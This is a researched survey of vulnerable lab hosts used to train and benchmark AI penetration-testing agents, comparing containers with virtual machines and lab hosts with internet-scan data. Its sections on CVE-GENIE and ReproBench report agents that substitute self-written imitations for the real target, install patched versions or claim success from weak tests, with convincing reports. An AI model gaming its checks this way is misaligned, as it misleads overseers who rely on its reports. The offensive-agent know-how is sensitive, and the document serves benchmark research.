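# Vulnerable lab machines for training and testing security agents, and how closely they match live hosts

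## Vulnerable lab machines and how an agent is tested on them

A vulnerable lab machine, or lab host, is a computer that someone has deliberately made insecure and keeps on an isolated network so that people or programs can practise attacking it. Security students have long learned on these machines. Since 2023, researchers have also used them to train and test security agents, which are AI systems that use tools to attack or defend computers over many steps with little or no human help. Most of this research concerns penetration testing, which means attacking an organisation's computers with its permission to find the weak points before a criminal does.

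Researchers use lab machines partly for legal reasons. Attacking a live host (a computer in real use on the internet or a company network) is a crime almost everywhere unless the owner agrees. A live host also changes from day to day because its owner updates the software, other people use it, and an earlier attack may have left something behind, so nobody can run exactly the same experiment on it twice. A lab host avoids both problems. But the experimenter decides everything on it, so an agent's success there is evidence about live hosts only to the extent that the lab host resembles them.

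### Ports, services, banners and CVEs

Every computer on a network has a numeric address and some 65,000 numbered ports on which programs can listen. A program that answers requests on a port is a service. Web servers usually listen on port 80 or 443, and SSH, the standard service for remote login, on port 22. Someone who knows only a host's address will normally start with a scan, which tries many ports and records the ones that answer. The reply often includes a banner, a short text with the service's name and version. A scanner infers which software and operating system the host runs from the banners and smaller peculiarities in the replies, which together form the host's fingerprint.

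An attacker wants to learn the software version because known flaws affect particular versions. A public catalogue gives each of these flaws a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. CVE-2014-0160, or Heartbleed, is a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that lets an outsider read parts of a computer's memory. *NICE* (Nguyen, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) uses Heartbleed as its worked example. The flaw is present in OpenSSL 1.0.1f and was fixed in 1.0.1g. Many of the flaws in agent research are more serious than Heartbleed and allow remote code execution, meaning that an attacker can run code on the host over the network.

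Experimenters build lab hosts as virtual machines or containers. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, including the kernel, the core program that manages memory and hardware. A container is an isolated group of processes that shares the kernel of the machine it runs on. Containers use fewer resources and start faster than virtual machines, but without their own kernel they cannot reproduce kernel flaws. Docker is the usual software for running containers.

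### Inside one Vulhub entry

Vulhub is an open-source collection of vulnerable Docker containers that a group of security researchers started in 2017. According to its site, it has "over 100 different vulnerable environments". That figure is best treated as a minimum, since *AutoEG* (2026), a study of automated attacks on web applications, used 104 Vulhub environments after excluding everything that was not a web application. Vulhub was still adding entries in 2026, including at least one for a CVE with a 2026 number.

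A Vulhub entry is a directory holding a few text files. A typical one covers S2-057, a remote-code-execution flaw in the Java web framework Apache Struts. Its main file is a Compose file, which tells Docker how to start one or more containers. Starlog's *Vulhub*, a machine-written guide to the project, reproduces the few-line file. The file declares a single service and names its image, the stored file system from which Docker makes the container. The image's label ends in 2.3.34, which pins the version, so Docker will fetch Struts 2.3.34, which has the flaw, even if repaired releases have come out since. The last line connects port 8080 of the machine that runs Docker to port 8080 inside the container. A scan of that machine will find a web service on port 8080 and nothing else from the container.

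The application behind the port is a demonstration site that comes with Struts. It has no customers or staff accounts, and no other programs run beside it. Like every Vulhub entry, the directory also contains a write-up explaining how to reproduce the attack. These write-ups make the collection useful for teaching, but the solution may also be in a language model's training data.

Pinning protects an entry against upgrades, but the entry still depends on images and download links hosted on servers that somebody has to maintain. Nguyen and colleagues regard this dependence as Vulhub's main long-term weakness. They could not reproduce most of the vulnerabilities in vultest, an older tool with a similar purpose, because the base images were no longer accessible. Still, a working entry saves a lot of labour. They cite a 2018 study of 368 memory-error vulnerabilities in which researchers spent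 more than 3,600 hours and reproduced 54.9% of them.

### Vulhub, VulnHub, Metasploitable and Hack The Box

Vulhub is easy to confuse with VulnHub, an older kind of resource. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) lists VulnHub among the practice platforms that agent researchers use. It also lists Metasploitable 2, a teaching machine for the attack toolkit Metasploit, and Hack The Box, a commercial training site.

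| Resource | Form | What one target contains | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulhub | Containers | Usually one CVE | The researcher's own machine |
| VulnHub | Downloadable virtual machines | A whole practice computer, often with several flaws | The researcher's own machine |
| Metasploitable 2 | One downloadable virtual machine | Many flaws side by side | The researcher's own machine |
| Hack The Box | Hosted machines and challenges | A prepared puzzle that ends in a secret string | The company's cloud |

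A laboratory can keep a copy of a VulnHub machine and run it again years later. Hack The Box does not publish the build instructions for its challenges, so nobody can rebuild them locally, and Happe and Cito count it among the "walled gardens". Scores also count different things. PenHeal, one of the agents in their review, was tested on Metasploitable as a single task with ten vulnerabilities, whereas a Vulhub entry usually gives one pass-or-fail result. Ten successes can therefore come from ten separate hosts or from ten vulnerabilities on one host.

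Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *PentestAgent* why they built their tests on Vulhub. They also considered VulnHub and the OWASP Benchmark, a set of deliberately flawed web test cases. Together these offer thousands of environments, but both needed a lot of manual setup and neither had difficulty ratings. Vulhub had "over a hundred" environments that practitioners already knew and used. Its containers were easy to set up because text files define them, and Docker isolated them well enough for attacks.

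The link to CVE numbers also mattered because each CVE has public scores. The team used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to judge how hard a flaw is to exploit. They measured realism with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit the flaw in practice.

This last argument is weaker than the others. A high EPSS score suggests that attackers care about the flaw, but it doesn't indicate whether live hosts with the flaw resemble the container. The 67 targets that Shen and colleagues assembled were mostly easy, with 50 rated easy, 11 medium and 6 hard.

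Other teams have found the one-CVE design too narrow. Existing environments did not support the multi-stage attacks that *PentestEval* (2025) needed, so it extended Vulhub and other open-source projects by hand. Two certified penetration testers chose the software and configurations, and three more experts annotated and cross-checked the results.

### One trial from start to reset

For each trial, Shen and colleagues used two virtual machines on the same virtual network. The attacking machine ran Kali Linux, a Linux distribution with security tools preinstalled. The victim machine ran the vulnerable container in Docker, and the container was reachable at the victim machine's address. To avoid interference, they turned off every other service listening on a port of the victim machine, including SSH. Critics of Vulhub tests often object that the vulnerable service is alone on the host, as it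 was here.

PentestAgent then received the target's address. It consists of several language-model agents with separate jobs. The first scanned the host until it could identify the application running there. The host ran only one service, so choosing which to attack took little skill. The next agent searched the web, vulnerability databases and code repositories for flaws in that application and for programs that exploit them. A planning agent ranked the exploits, and an execution agent tried them in turn, using error messages to correct its commands. With GPT-4, the system completed 74.2% of its tasks without help, and with GPT-3.5 it completed 60.6%. Both models are long out of date, so these figures are weak evidence of what agents can do now.

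*AUTOPENBENCH* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) turned the same procedure into a standard test with 33 tasks. The agent works from one container and attacks others over a private Docker network. Twenty-two of the tasks are artificial and resemble exercises from a security course, such as a weak password or a service on an unusual port. The other 11 use CVEs from 2014 to 2024, including Heartbleed. Metasploit has a ready-made exploit for each of these 11, so the agent has to recognise a known flaw and apply a known attack. The shortest solutions range from 3 to 19 commands.

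They also divided each task into milestones. In one of the easy tasks, the agent has to find the target on the network, identify its SSH service, work out the password of a student account and log in. It then has to notice that the account can act as administrator and use that right to read a file that only the administrator can open. A language model compares the agent's log with the list of milestones, and a person can correct its judgement. In 2024, the best result for an agent working alone was 21% of the tasks, including only one of the 11 CVEs. With a human assisting, it was 64%. Agents have improved a good deal since then. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2025 system, xOffense, that reached 72.72% on the same benchmark.

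After each trial, the experimenter resets the target by destroying the container, along with its stored data, and starting a new one from the same image. Otherwise, a changed password, crashed service or leftover file from one attempt could help or hinder the next. *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (2026) required an exactly repeatable reset for all 20 of its containerised targets, each with one main flaw. The agent may need a reset as well. Gioacchini and colleagues object that AutoAttacker, an earlier agent, carried memories from one task to the next, so its results were no longer independent of each other.

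### Flags, shells and other checks of success

Many benchmarks borrow their test of success from capture-the-flag contests (CTFs), in which players break into a prepared system to find a secret string, the flag, and submit it as proof. In AutoPenBench's CVE tasks, the flag is placed where only a successful attack can reach it. A program can grade the attempt by comparing two strings, which is quick and unambiguous. Vulhub was made for human learners, who can see for themselves whether an attack has worked. *Shell or Nothing* (2025) argues that platforms of this kind have no built-in way to verify a compromise or track an agent's progress. Researchers who use Vulhub have to add the check themselves.

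*Shell or Nothing* instead favours requiring a shell, an interactive command line on the target, arguing that real penetration testers typically want control of a host and that finding a flag is a different goal. The two criteria can give different results. AutoPenBench includes flaws in the programs Jenkins and Grafana that let an outsider read files. An agent could use such a flaw to read the flag without ever running a command on the host, which would count as a success if the test required a flag but a failure if it required a shell. Requiring a shell also excludes flaws such as Heartbleed that expose secrets but give no control. Shen and colleagues used a looser rule. Any working exploit counted for their Vulhub targets, and for Hack The Box the agent had to gain access to the machine. Their 74.2% is therefore not comparable with a percentage of flags or shells.

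Nguyen and colleagues focus on the lab host. Their framework builds virtual machines and provides a fixed set of checks: whether a user has gained administrator rights, whether a file exists or contains a certain text, and whether the processor is overloaded. Anyone who contributes a vulnerability must use these checks to show that the attack works, and cannot write new ones. This restriction matters most when the contributor is an AI agent, which might otherwise write a test that always passes. They had such an agent build entries for 110 CVEs, and a separate evaluator accepted 60 of them.

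### Training on a lab host and testing on it

An experimenter can use the same container to measure how often a fixed model succeeds or to train the model on the results of its attempts. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has spread as a training method since 2025. The model makes many attempts, a program checks each one, and the training procedure reinforces the behaviour that led to success. Capturing the flag, which counts as success in a test, earns the reward in training. He and colleagues found that CTF platforms now serve both purposes. They add that a model needs a great many attempts because successful attacks are rare, and that resetting the target for each attempt takes a lot of resources.

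A hundred or so Vulhub entries are a small supply under those conditions. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) describes a training collection of 69,854 environments that its automatic process could build. Each environment is isolated, uses pinned software, can be reset, and has automatic checks for both the attack and the repair. They differ somewhat from Vulhub's lab hosts because the agent starts with unfamiliar source code and looks for the flaw there, whereas a penetration tester usually starts with an address and a scan.

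Models can also learn from texts about lab hosts without accessing the hosts themselves. He and colleagues list Cipher, a model trained on 300 write-ups of Hack The Box machines. Testers would learn very little about how Cipher handles new machines by testing it on those same ones. They ought to keep some hosts out of training altogether, but that is hard to guarantee with collections as public as Vulhub and Hack The Box.

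### What reviews of the field have found

Three reviews give an idea of how researchers use these labs. Happe and Cito examined 19 papers, published up to May 2025, that describe 18 prototype agents. He et al. covered 81 papers up to June 2026. Five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, reviewed 111 experimental studies from 2025 and 2026. Markovic (2026) reported on their review on 2 December in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*. Where the first two reviews agree, it is partly because they cover many of the same papers, including PentestGPT and AutoPenBench.

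In all but two of the papers that Happe and Cito examined, the agent attacked a single host, either at an address the experimenters supplied or through a command line they had already opened for it. Happe and Cito mark nine of the testbeds in this early sample as virtual machines and three as containers, and leave the other six unmarked. The testbeds had between 1 and 200 tasks, with a median of 15. With 15 tasks, one additional success raises the score by almost seven percentage points.

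Few papers test agents on live targets. He and colleagues label about two thirds of the papers as using a Docker or virtual-machine lab, and six as using a live target. Even six is a generous count, because one of them, ARACNE, attacked a honeypot, which is a decoy host set up to attract and record attackers. Another is hackingBuddyGPT, the prototype behind a 2023 paper by Happe and a colleague. Happe and Cito give its target as lin.security, a practice machine from VulnHub.

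Happe and Cito found that every paper they reviewed reported a binary success rate, and only six analyzed the steps in between. He and colleagues object that under binary scoring, an agent that completes every step of an attack except submitting the flag gets the same zero as one that never found the host. They also suspect that CTF-style tests overstate what agents can do in real engagements, because the target is already identified and nothing defends it. Their own figures loosely support this. The average of the best reported success rates fell from 30% in 2023 to 25% in 2024 and below 15% in 2025 and 2026, while agents improved and benchmarks became larger and more realistic, although the 2023 value comes from only one benchmark.

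Other researchers cannot always check the results. Happe and Cito found one public benchmark among those that teams had built themselves. Of five others, two named their CVEs, so an outsider could rebuild the targets, and three gave only rough categories of attack.

The San Bernardino review is mainly about agents' failures, but it also bears on the labs. According to Markovic, the review found that agents handle separate stages of an attack but lose track of passwords, sessions and network routes when moving from one stage to the next. They also accept plausible-looking output as proof that an action worked. The reviewers therefore warn against letting one model both carry out an action and judge its success. They also want testers to measure how completely an agent restores the files, services and permissions it has changed. A Vulhub trial does not test this cleanup, because the experimenter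 deletes the container. A lab with only one machine also cannot show whether an agent confuses the passwords of different machines, and most of the labs in the earlier reviews would have missed that failure.

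## Experiments comparing containers with virtual machines

Researchers usually choose between containers and virtual machines for convenience, but if the same vulnerable software behaved differently in the two, an agent's score would depend partly on that choice. Nakata and Otsuka (2020) compared them directly in *Evaluation of Vulnerability Reproducibility in Container-Based Cyber Range*, which looks at practice networks for training security staff. Most existing cyber ranges use virtual machines, and building and maintaining one can cost millions of dollars. Containers needed less than a tenth of the memory, processor time and storage in their tests, so they wanted to know whether container-based ranges would still have the same vulnerabilities.

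### Two copies of Metasploitable

Nakata and Otsuka ran the teaching machine Metasploitable 2 and its successor, Metasploitable 3, as virtual machines in VirtualBox. No official container versions existed, so they made their own. They packed each virtual machine's files into an archive, leaving out a few directories that a container does not need, and used Docker to turn the archive into an image. Each container therefore had the same programs and settings files as its virtual machine, but it ran only the processes that its builder had chosen to start, whereas a virtual machine boots an operating system, which then starts the services.

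Nakata and Otsuka examined the container and virtual machine versions with four scanners. OpenVAS looks for known CVEs across a whole host, and Nmap finds open ports and identifies the services behind them. ZAP sends test inputs to web applications and checks the replies for signs of a flaw, while Nikto checks a web server against a list of published problems. They then ran 21 Metasploit modules against flaws that the scanners had found, and compared the outcome and screen output on the two versions.

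To sum up the results in one number, they used Jaccard similarity. It compares two sets, A and B, by dividing the number of items they share by the number of different items they contain between them:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

J is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. For example, a scan of the virtual machine might find a file server, SSH, a web server and a database, while a scan of the container finds all but the file server. The sets share three of the four items, so J = 3/4 = 0.75. If the container also had a mail server that the virtual machine lacked, J would be 3/5 = 0.6. Starting the missing file server instead would raise J to 1. J gives all items equal weight, whether they are harmless banners or flaws that give an attacker control of the host.

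### Where the counts differed

Nakata and Otsuka give J as 0.993 in their results and 0.997 in their conclusion, without explaining the difference. They use the lower figure in the abstract, where they write that "99.3% of the vulnerabilities are reproducible". The final OpenVAS, Nmap and Nikto results were identical for the container and virtual machine versions, and all 21 Metasploit modules worked on both. The remaining differences all came from ZAP, nearly all of them on Metasploitable 2.

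| ZAP findings on Metasploitable 2 | Virtual machine | Container |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected cross-site scripting (a page returns an attacker's script to the visitor) | 1,075 | 1,000 |
| Command injection (input runs as a command on the server) | 361 | 342 |
| SQL injection (input runs as a database command) | 358 | 422 |
| File inclusion (the application loads a file of the attacker's choosing) | 209 | 206 |
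| Path traversal (a request reaches files outside the website's folder) | 21 | 21 |

These counts are hard to reconcile with 0.993 if J is the share of individual findings that match. Even if all 358 SQL injection findings on the virtual machine were among the 422 on the container, J for that row would be only 358/422, or 0.85. The same generous assumption gives 0.94 for all of ZAP's findings on Metasploitable 2, and about 0.95 for all the scans and attacks together. Averaging over types of flaw gives about 0.99, because a type with one finding then counts as much as a type with a thousand. Nakata and Otsuka probably calculated J in a similar way, since they also chart the match rate by type. If so, the 99.3% in the abstract is not the percentage of individual vulnerabilities that matched.

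The differences in ZAP findings don't necessarily mean that either version lacked a flaw, because ZAP can report the same weakness once for each page and input field where it appears. Where the container had fewer findings, Nakata and Otsuka suspect stopped services, wrong settings or missing files. Where it had more, they thought the way a container uses its host's resources might be the cause, but they did not establish this. They published only one count for each machine. A second scan of the same virtual machine would have helped show how much the count varies between scans.

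### What the agreement depended on

The OpenVAS and Nmap results agreed perfectly only after repairs. At first, the scanners missed several CVEs and services on the containers, especially services for remote connections. Nakata and Otsuka looked up what was missing, started the services, corrected the settings and scanned again until the results matched. This is a fair way to find out whether a container can reproduce a virtual machine, but it doesn't show how closely a container matches before repairs, and they don't report J for that stage.

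They could make these repairs because they had the virtual machine to compare with. Someone who writes a Vulhub entry normally has no matching virtual machine. The entry also starts from the files that one application needs rather than a complete disk, so it may lack ordinary tools as well as services. The high J for Metasploitable therefore can't be assumed to apply to Vulhub.

Nakata and Otsuka also used an unusual network setup, with the containers on the same network segment as the host machine and no restrictions on traffic between them. With Docker's standard network, a builder has to connect each port to the outside, as in the Struts entry, and a scan from another machine would have missed any Metasploitable service whose port the builder had not connected.

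Their definition of reproducibility covers physical computers, virtual machines and containers. They measured only the last two and assumed that a virtual machine is nearly identical to a physical computer. That assumption is reasonable for most server programs, but it only concerns running the same software on different hardware. Metasploitable is a teaching machine full of old flaws that nobody would run as a company server, so whether lab hosts resemble live hosts needs to be measured separately.

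The experiment still supports the narrower conclusion that, for flaws in ordinary server programs, the choice between a container and a virtual machine probably makes little difference as long as the same services are running and the attacker can reach them. The Metasploit results are the best evidence because they involve real attacks on flaws such as Heartbleed and several in the file-sharing program Samba. But only nine of the 21 modules belong to Metasploit's exploit category. The others mostly collect information, read leaked memory or try to log in.

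### Flaws that need a separate kernel

Programs make requests to the kernel, known as system calls, to open files, send data or get memory. In a container, these requests go to the host's kernel. The directories that Nakata and Otsuka left out of their images included /boot, where Linux normally keeps its kernel. The container version of Metasploitable therefore ran old server programs on the newer kernel of an Ubuntu 18.04 host, and it lacked any flaw that existed only in the old kernel.

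An experimenter could deliberately run containers on a host with a vulnerable kernel, but a successful attack would let the agent break out of the lab and affect the host and all its other containers. Nakata and Otsuka therefore exclude kernel flaws from their claim, along with attacks on the host's configuration and on the files that containers need to run. This leaves a gap in container labs, because an attacker with an ordinary account on a Linux host may use a kernel flaw to become its administrator.

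The shared kernel can also affect a host's fingerprint. Nmap guesses the operating system partly from how the kernel answers unusual network packets, so a container may look like the machine it runs on. Nakata and Otsuka say their Nmap results matched, but their table covers only ports and service versions, so readers can't check whether the operating system guesses matched.

Attacks that use up a computer's resources also have different effects in containers and virtual machines. When a program in one of Nakata and Otsuka's virtual machines reached its memory limit, it slowed down and the other virtual machines ran normally. A program in a container could keep taking memory until the physical machine ran short, which slowed everything down, including the host. Filling the disk from a virtual machine stopped only that virtual machine, but filling it from a container stopped the entire computer.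 An agent that tries a denial-of-service attack in a container could therefore spoil other trials on the same machine. Docker can limit the memory and storage a container uses. Nakata and Otsuka think this may reduce the problem to an acceptable level, but they report no test of it.

### How a builder can check that the flaw works

A faithful copy is useful only if the original has the intended flaw and an attacker can exploit it. Builders check this in very different ways.

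The weakest check is that the software starts. *ScenarioForge* (Acosta, Kotal and Piplai, 2026) describes a system that assembles exercises from 294 Vulhub images and 85 generators of other challenges. All 226 published scenarios passed automatic checks that the containers were running, the right ports were open and the necessary files were in place. Of the scenarios' 867 steps, 457 depend on a vulnerability. The system can carry out some of the other steps automatically, but it leaves the attacks on vulnerable hosts to a participant or a separate program. The checks therefore show that the exercises are ready to use, but not that each of the 457 attacks works.

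A builder can also compare the installed software with a list of known vulnerabilities. *Design of an AI Agent for the Generation of Vulnerable Virtual Environments* (Sannia, 2025) did this for 100 CVEs that already had Vulhub entries. An agent built a new Docker environment for each CVE, and the program Docker Scout then listed the known flaws in the environment's images. The better result from two language models, with three attempts each, was a working environment for 78 CVEs. Docker Scout found the intended CVE in only 22 of those environments.

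The real number is probably higher. In an earlier test with 20 CVEs, Sannia also tried to attack the environments by hand, and some attacks succeeded where Docker Scout had found nothing. Docker Scout could also flag an environment that can't be exploited, since a vulnerable version may be harmless if a necessary feature is switched off, so only an attack can confirm that an environment is exploitable.

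Each entry in NICE, a framework by Nguyen and colleagues, defines one or more virtual machines and includes a script that starts them, runs a publicly available exploit and checks the result. The machines run NixOS, a Linux distribution in which a text file can describe the whole system, including its kernel.

The Heartbleed recipe uses three virtual machines. A server runs OpenSSL 1.0.1e, a client sends it a message containing a secret number, and an attacker runs the exploit against the server. The test passes only if the client's number appears in the leaked data the attacker saved. Passing is much better evidence that the server is vulnerable than its OpenSSL version number, because the exploit has to actually leak data.

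A test can still pass for the wrong reason, for example if the attacker's machine already has the secret. Repeating the test with the patched version of OpenSSL can catch this. If the attack still seems to succeed, the test is faulty. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using patched versions as negative controls, but report no results from doing so across their collection.

The collection has 56 CVEs, including three kernel flaws, and most are from 2014 to 2026. The recipes should also last longer than container images. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study, by three of the same researchers, in which 99.5% of packages for Nix, the system underlying NixOS, could still be rebuilt more than five years later. Sannia found that Docker Hub, the main public store of images, still listed old PHP images with a flaw from 2012, but current versions of Docker could not load their outdated format. The agent kept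 trying one old version after another when it used GPT-4o, but with GPT-5 it downloaded the old release from PHP's own archive and built a new image.

### Agents that build lab hosts

Making lab hosts by hand is slow, so since 2025 several teams have tried to automate it with language-model agents. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) presents CVE-GENIE, which starts from a CVE number and the program's source code. One group of agents installs the vulnerable version, another writes an exploit, and a third writes a program that tests whether the exploit worked. A separate critic reviews the work at each stage. CVE-GENIE reproduced 428 of 841 CVEs, at an average cost of $2.77 each.

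The system included critics because the other agents took shortcuts. When installation failed, an agent sometimes wrote a simplified imitation of the program and used that instead. In other cases, it installed the latest version, in which the flaw had already been fixed, or assumed that a server was running without checking. Agents usually corrected small mistakes after feedback from the critics, but an agent that had built an imitation often kept it even after five rounds of criticism. When Ullah and colleagues removed the critics and tested the system on 15 CVEs that the full version had reproduced reliably, it reproduced only eight, and false reproductions rose by 47%.

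The main example shows how a weak test can accept a false result. The flaw makes sqlparse, a Python library, crash when it receives deeply nested brackets. The first version of the test only looked for the error's name in the output, so any program that printed that name would have passed. After criticism, the agent added checks that the installed version was vulnerable and that the error had come from the library's own code.

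Nguyen and colleagues took the 110 CVEs for their agent experiment from the same set of 841. Their agent's 60 successful attempts cost less, at an average of $0.73 each. The two success rates are not directly comparable because they kept only flaws in Linux software that had a public exploit, while about half of the CVEs in the full set had no exploit in their security advisory. They also used a newer model and stopped each attempt after 90 minutes, a limit that 34 of the 110 attempts reached.

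The researchers reviewed 12 of the 60 successes by hand and found no false ones, but with such a small sample, as many as one in five of the successes could be false. They did find recipes that were unrealistic or unreliable. In one, the server's configuration already contained information about the attacker. A few tests passed during the evaluation and on the researchers' own machines but failed on the automated test service.

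Automatic construction also works better for some kinds of software than others. CVE-GENIE reproduced 73% of CVEs in libraries and frameworks but only 45% in web applications and 18% in desktop programs. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) found a similar pattern in 80 CVEs. The agents it tested did well with simple libraries but consistently failed when a flaw required several connected services and a login.

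This bias matters for penetration testing because a vulnerable library alone does not make a lab host. In the sqlparse example, a script on the same computer triggers the crash, with no port to scan or service to identify. Some flaws need more than one machine even in a minimal reproduction. *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification* (2025) cites CVE-2025-0665, which requires a vulnerable client in one container and a web server in another. The paper's agent therefore decides how many containers to use before writing the configuration.

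### When the agent attacks an imitation

*ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents replace the real target with an imitation. It used 30 flaws in firmware, the built-in software of devices such as routers and cameras. Ten were command injections, ten were ways around a login, and ten were buffer overflows, in which too much input overwrites memory. Given only a CVE number, the agent had to find and unpack the right firmware, locate the vulnerable program, get it running without the original device, and then trigger the flaw.

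The second-to-last stage is especially hard. The program may have been compiled for a different type of processor and may expect settings or hardware that only the device has. The researchers must therefore emulate the device, which means running the original program on a software imitation of its hardware. An agent can avoid this difficulty by writing a new program with the same flaw and attacking that instead.

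The scoring system divides 100 points for carrying out the work among six stages. An agent that attacks an imitation can still earn points for earlier stages, such as finding the real firmware, but gets none for running the service or triggering the flaw. A language model assigns the points and must cite a file or a log line for each award.

Five models each attempted all 30 CVEs three times, or 450 runs in total. In 204 runs (45.3%), the main failure was that the agent had used an imitation instead of the real firmware. Many of these runs ended with a real crash, a correctly written exploit and a convincing report, so a benchmark that required only a working exploit could easily have accepted them. The agents triggered the flaw in the real firmware in 16 runs. At least one of the three attempts succeeded for eight of the 150 combinations of model and CVE (5.3%).

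Sometimes the imitation was unnecessary. For CVE-2020-14140, a flaw in Xiaomi routers, the agent assumed in 14 of the 15 runs that the firmware was unavailable and wrote an imitation server in Python without trying to download the firmware. In the remaining run, it tried and found the firmware on Xiaomi's public download server.

The exact share of imitations is uncertain. He, Wu and colleagues attribute only 15 failures to technical problems with the test system in their main analysis, but they state in an appendix that 81 runs failed for such reasons and left no record of the agent's actions. Without those 81 runs, the 204 imitations make up 55% of the total. The share was also measured on firmware, which is much harder to run than the open-source server programs in Vulhub, and with models that newer ones have since surpassed.

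The successful runs involved five of the 30 CVEs. In six runs, the router had the same type of processor as the test machine, so the agent could run the program without emulation. In another six, the manufacturer, MikroTik, offered its router software as a virtual-machine image. Only the remaining four, all by the model GLM-5.2, required the agent to emulate the processor and write substitutes for missing parts of the device.

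## Internet scans: what live hosts expose

Builders can test whether a lab host has its intended flaw, but they need other evidence to tell whether the host resembles live ones. Most of this evidence comes from internet-wide scans, which try to connect to every public address and record the responses. Companies such as Shodan and Censys scan continuously and let customers search the results.

### From port probe to software label

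A scan begins with a port probe, in which a program such as ZMap sends each address a request to open a connection on one port and records which addresses accept. Probing every address is practical for IPv4, the older internet address system, which has 3.70 billion non-reserved addresses according to *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026). The newer IPv6 has far too many addresses to probe them all, and the same study scanned only 139 million.

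The internet-scanning company Censys sends about 26.5 million probes a second (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025, *Censys*). Its scanners try roughly 200 important ports on every address each day, but take nine months to try all 65,000. In the meantime, the company uses statistical models to predict where else services are likely to be.

An accepted connection shows only that something is there, so the scanner next attempts a handshake, the opening exchange of a protocol such as the one web browsers and servers use. Censys first waits for the service to send a greeting, then tries the protocol normally used on that port, followed by other common ones. Even a wrong guess can help identify the service, because a mail server that receives a web request may reply with a recognisable mail error.

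Finally, the scanner labels the software. Censys compares the replies with about 10,000 known patterns to infer the product, manufacturer and version. Some companies then look up the version in a list of CVEs and tag the host as vulnerable without testing for the flaw.

Counting hosts by open port alone can greatly overstate how many run the expected service. For *LZR*, Izhikevich, Teixeira and Durumeric scanned a random 1% of IPv4 addresses in November 2019. On port 80, 86% of the hosts that accepted a connection completed a web handshake. On port 502, the standard port for the industrial protocol Modbus, only 9% ran Modbus. Some of the rest ran a different service, and others were firewalls that accept connections on behalf of the machines behind them. A few of these firewalls answered on nearly every port. In *All that Glitters is not Gold*, Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis (2025) found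 that searching for industrial equipment by port number alone returned about 23 times as many hosts as requiring a handshake.

### What a scan misses

An internet scan cannot reach a service if a firewall rejects the scanner, even if the firewall admits employees or customers. It also misses hosts that have only an internal address, as most computers on a typical company network do. These hosts matter in penetration testing because an attacker who breaks into one machine usually goes on to attack the machines behind it. Scan data therefore can't show whether a lab copy of an internal file server or database is realistic.

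Internet scans list each address as one host, but several machines can share an address. Mladenov and colleagues found 388 industrial devices at the same addresses as mail servers. The devices and mail servers were apparently separate machines behind shared routers, but a scan would list each address as one host with an odd mixture of services.

One web server can host many sites and use the name sent by the visitor's browser to select which one to return. Durumeric and colleagues write that most web services respond properly only to a request that includes the name, so a scan that uses only IP addresses misses them. Censys collects names from public certificate records and other sources and visits those sites separately.

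Scan data also go out of date. Only 68% of the apparently real industrial devices that Mladenov and colleagues saw in January 2024 were still at the same addresses in April, probably because internet providers had given many of the devices new addresses. Search engines differ a lot in how quickly they delete old entries. Durumeric and colleagues looked up 10,000 random addresses in five search engines and tried to connect to every service the engines listed.

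| Search engine | IPv4 services it reports | Estimated number that are current and not duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | 794 million | 730 million |
| Shodan | 810 million | 550 million |
| FOFA | 3.1 billion | 403 million |
| ZoomEye | 3.5 billion | 346 million |
| Netlas | 877 million | 270 million |

All the researchers worked for Censys, which performed best, but they describe the method in enough detail for a competitor to repeat it. The result also matters for lab design because at least one team has used FOFA to choose which common services to add to its lab hosts.

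Even Censys misses many services on less common ports. In a separate comparison with a random sample of addresses and ports, it had 98% of the services on the ten most common ports and 62% of those across all ports.

### Ports and services on a typical host

Public rankings of ports are often poorly documented. Zondex's *Statistics* page lists port 80 first, with 93.8 million hosts, followed by 443 with 73.0 million and 22 with 45.7 million. Ports 8085, 8089, 21, 8443, 8080 and 25 come next. The top three are plausible, since they are the usual ports for websites and remote login. Ports 80, 443, 22, 21 and 25 were also among the six most popular ports in the 2019 scans by Izhikevich and colleagues.

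The same page gives totals of 85.2 million hosts and 413.4 million open ports, or about 4.9 per host. But its count of 93.8 million for port 80 exceeds the number of hosts, and each host has only one port 80. The port counts probably include old or duplicate records, which would make the average unreliable too.

The average number of open ports per host would be a poor guide even with clean data, because a few hosts answer on thousands of ports. Durumeric and colleagues removed from their random sample the 0.2% of hosts that gave nearly identical replies on more than 20 ports. In a scan of every port, such hosts account for more "services" than all the legitimate hosts combined. A distribution is more useful, but the best one available covers only industrial equipment. Of the roughly 140,000 industrial hosts that Mladenov and colleagues found in April 2024, 89.2% had at most ten open ports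 and 94.2% had at most 30.

It is therefore hard to say how many services a realistic lab host should have. A host with one open port, as in most Vulhub trials, is possible on the internet. But a remotely managed web server will often also run SSH, which Shen and colleagues switched off for their trials.

Many services also run on nonstandard ports. Izhikevich and colleagues scanned all 65,535 ports on 0.1% of IPv4 addresses for services using ten protocols. Only 3.0% of web services using plain HTTP were on port 80, and 6.4% of services using the encryption protocol TLS were on port 443. A scanner would have to try about 25,000 ports to find 90% of the HTTP services. Only 5.5% of services using Telnet, an old remote-login protocol, were on its standard port, compared with 83.1% for the messaging protocol AMQP.

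Papers from 2025, including the one by Durumeric and colleagues, still usually cite the 3.0% figure, but it describes the internet of 2019. It also counts services rather than hosts, so a machine that returns the same web page on thousands of ports is counted thousands of times. The share of ordinary websites on unusual ports is probably much smaller than 97%. File transfer (FTP) services appear on unusual ports much less often. VPNCentral's *Nearly 6 million internet-facing FTP servers remain exposed in 2026, Censys warns* (2026) reports 5.95 million hosts, down 40% since 2024, and tens of thousands of FTP services on other ports, which would be around 1%.

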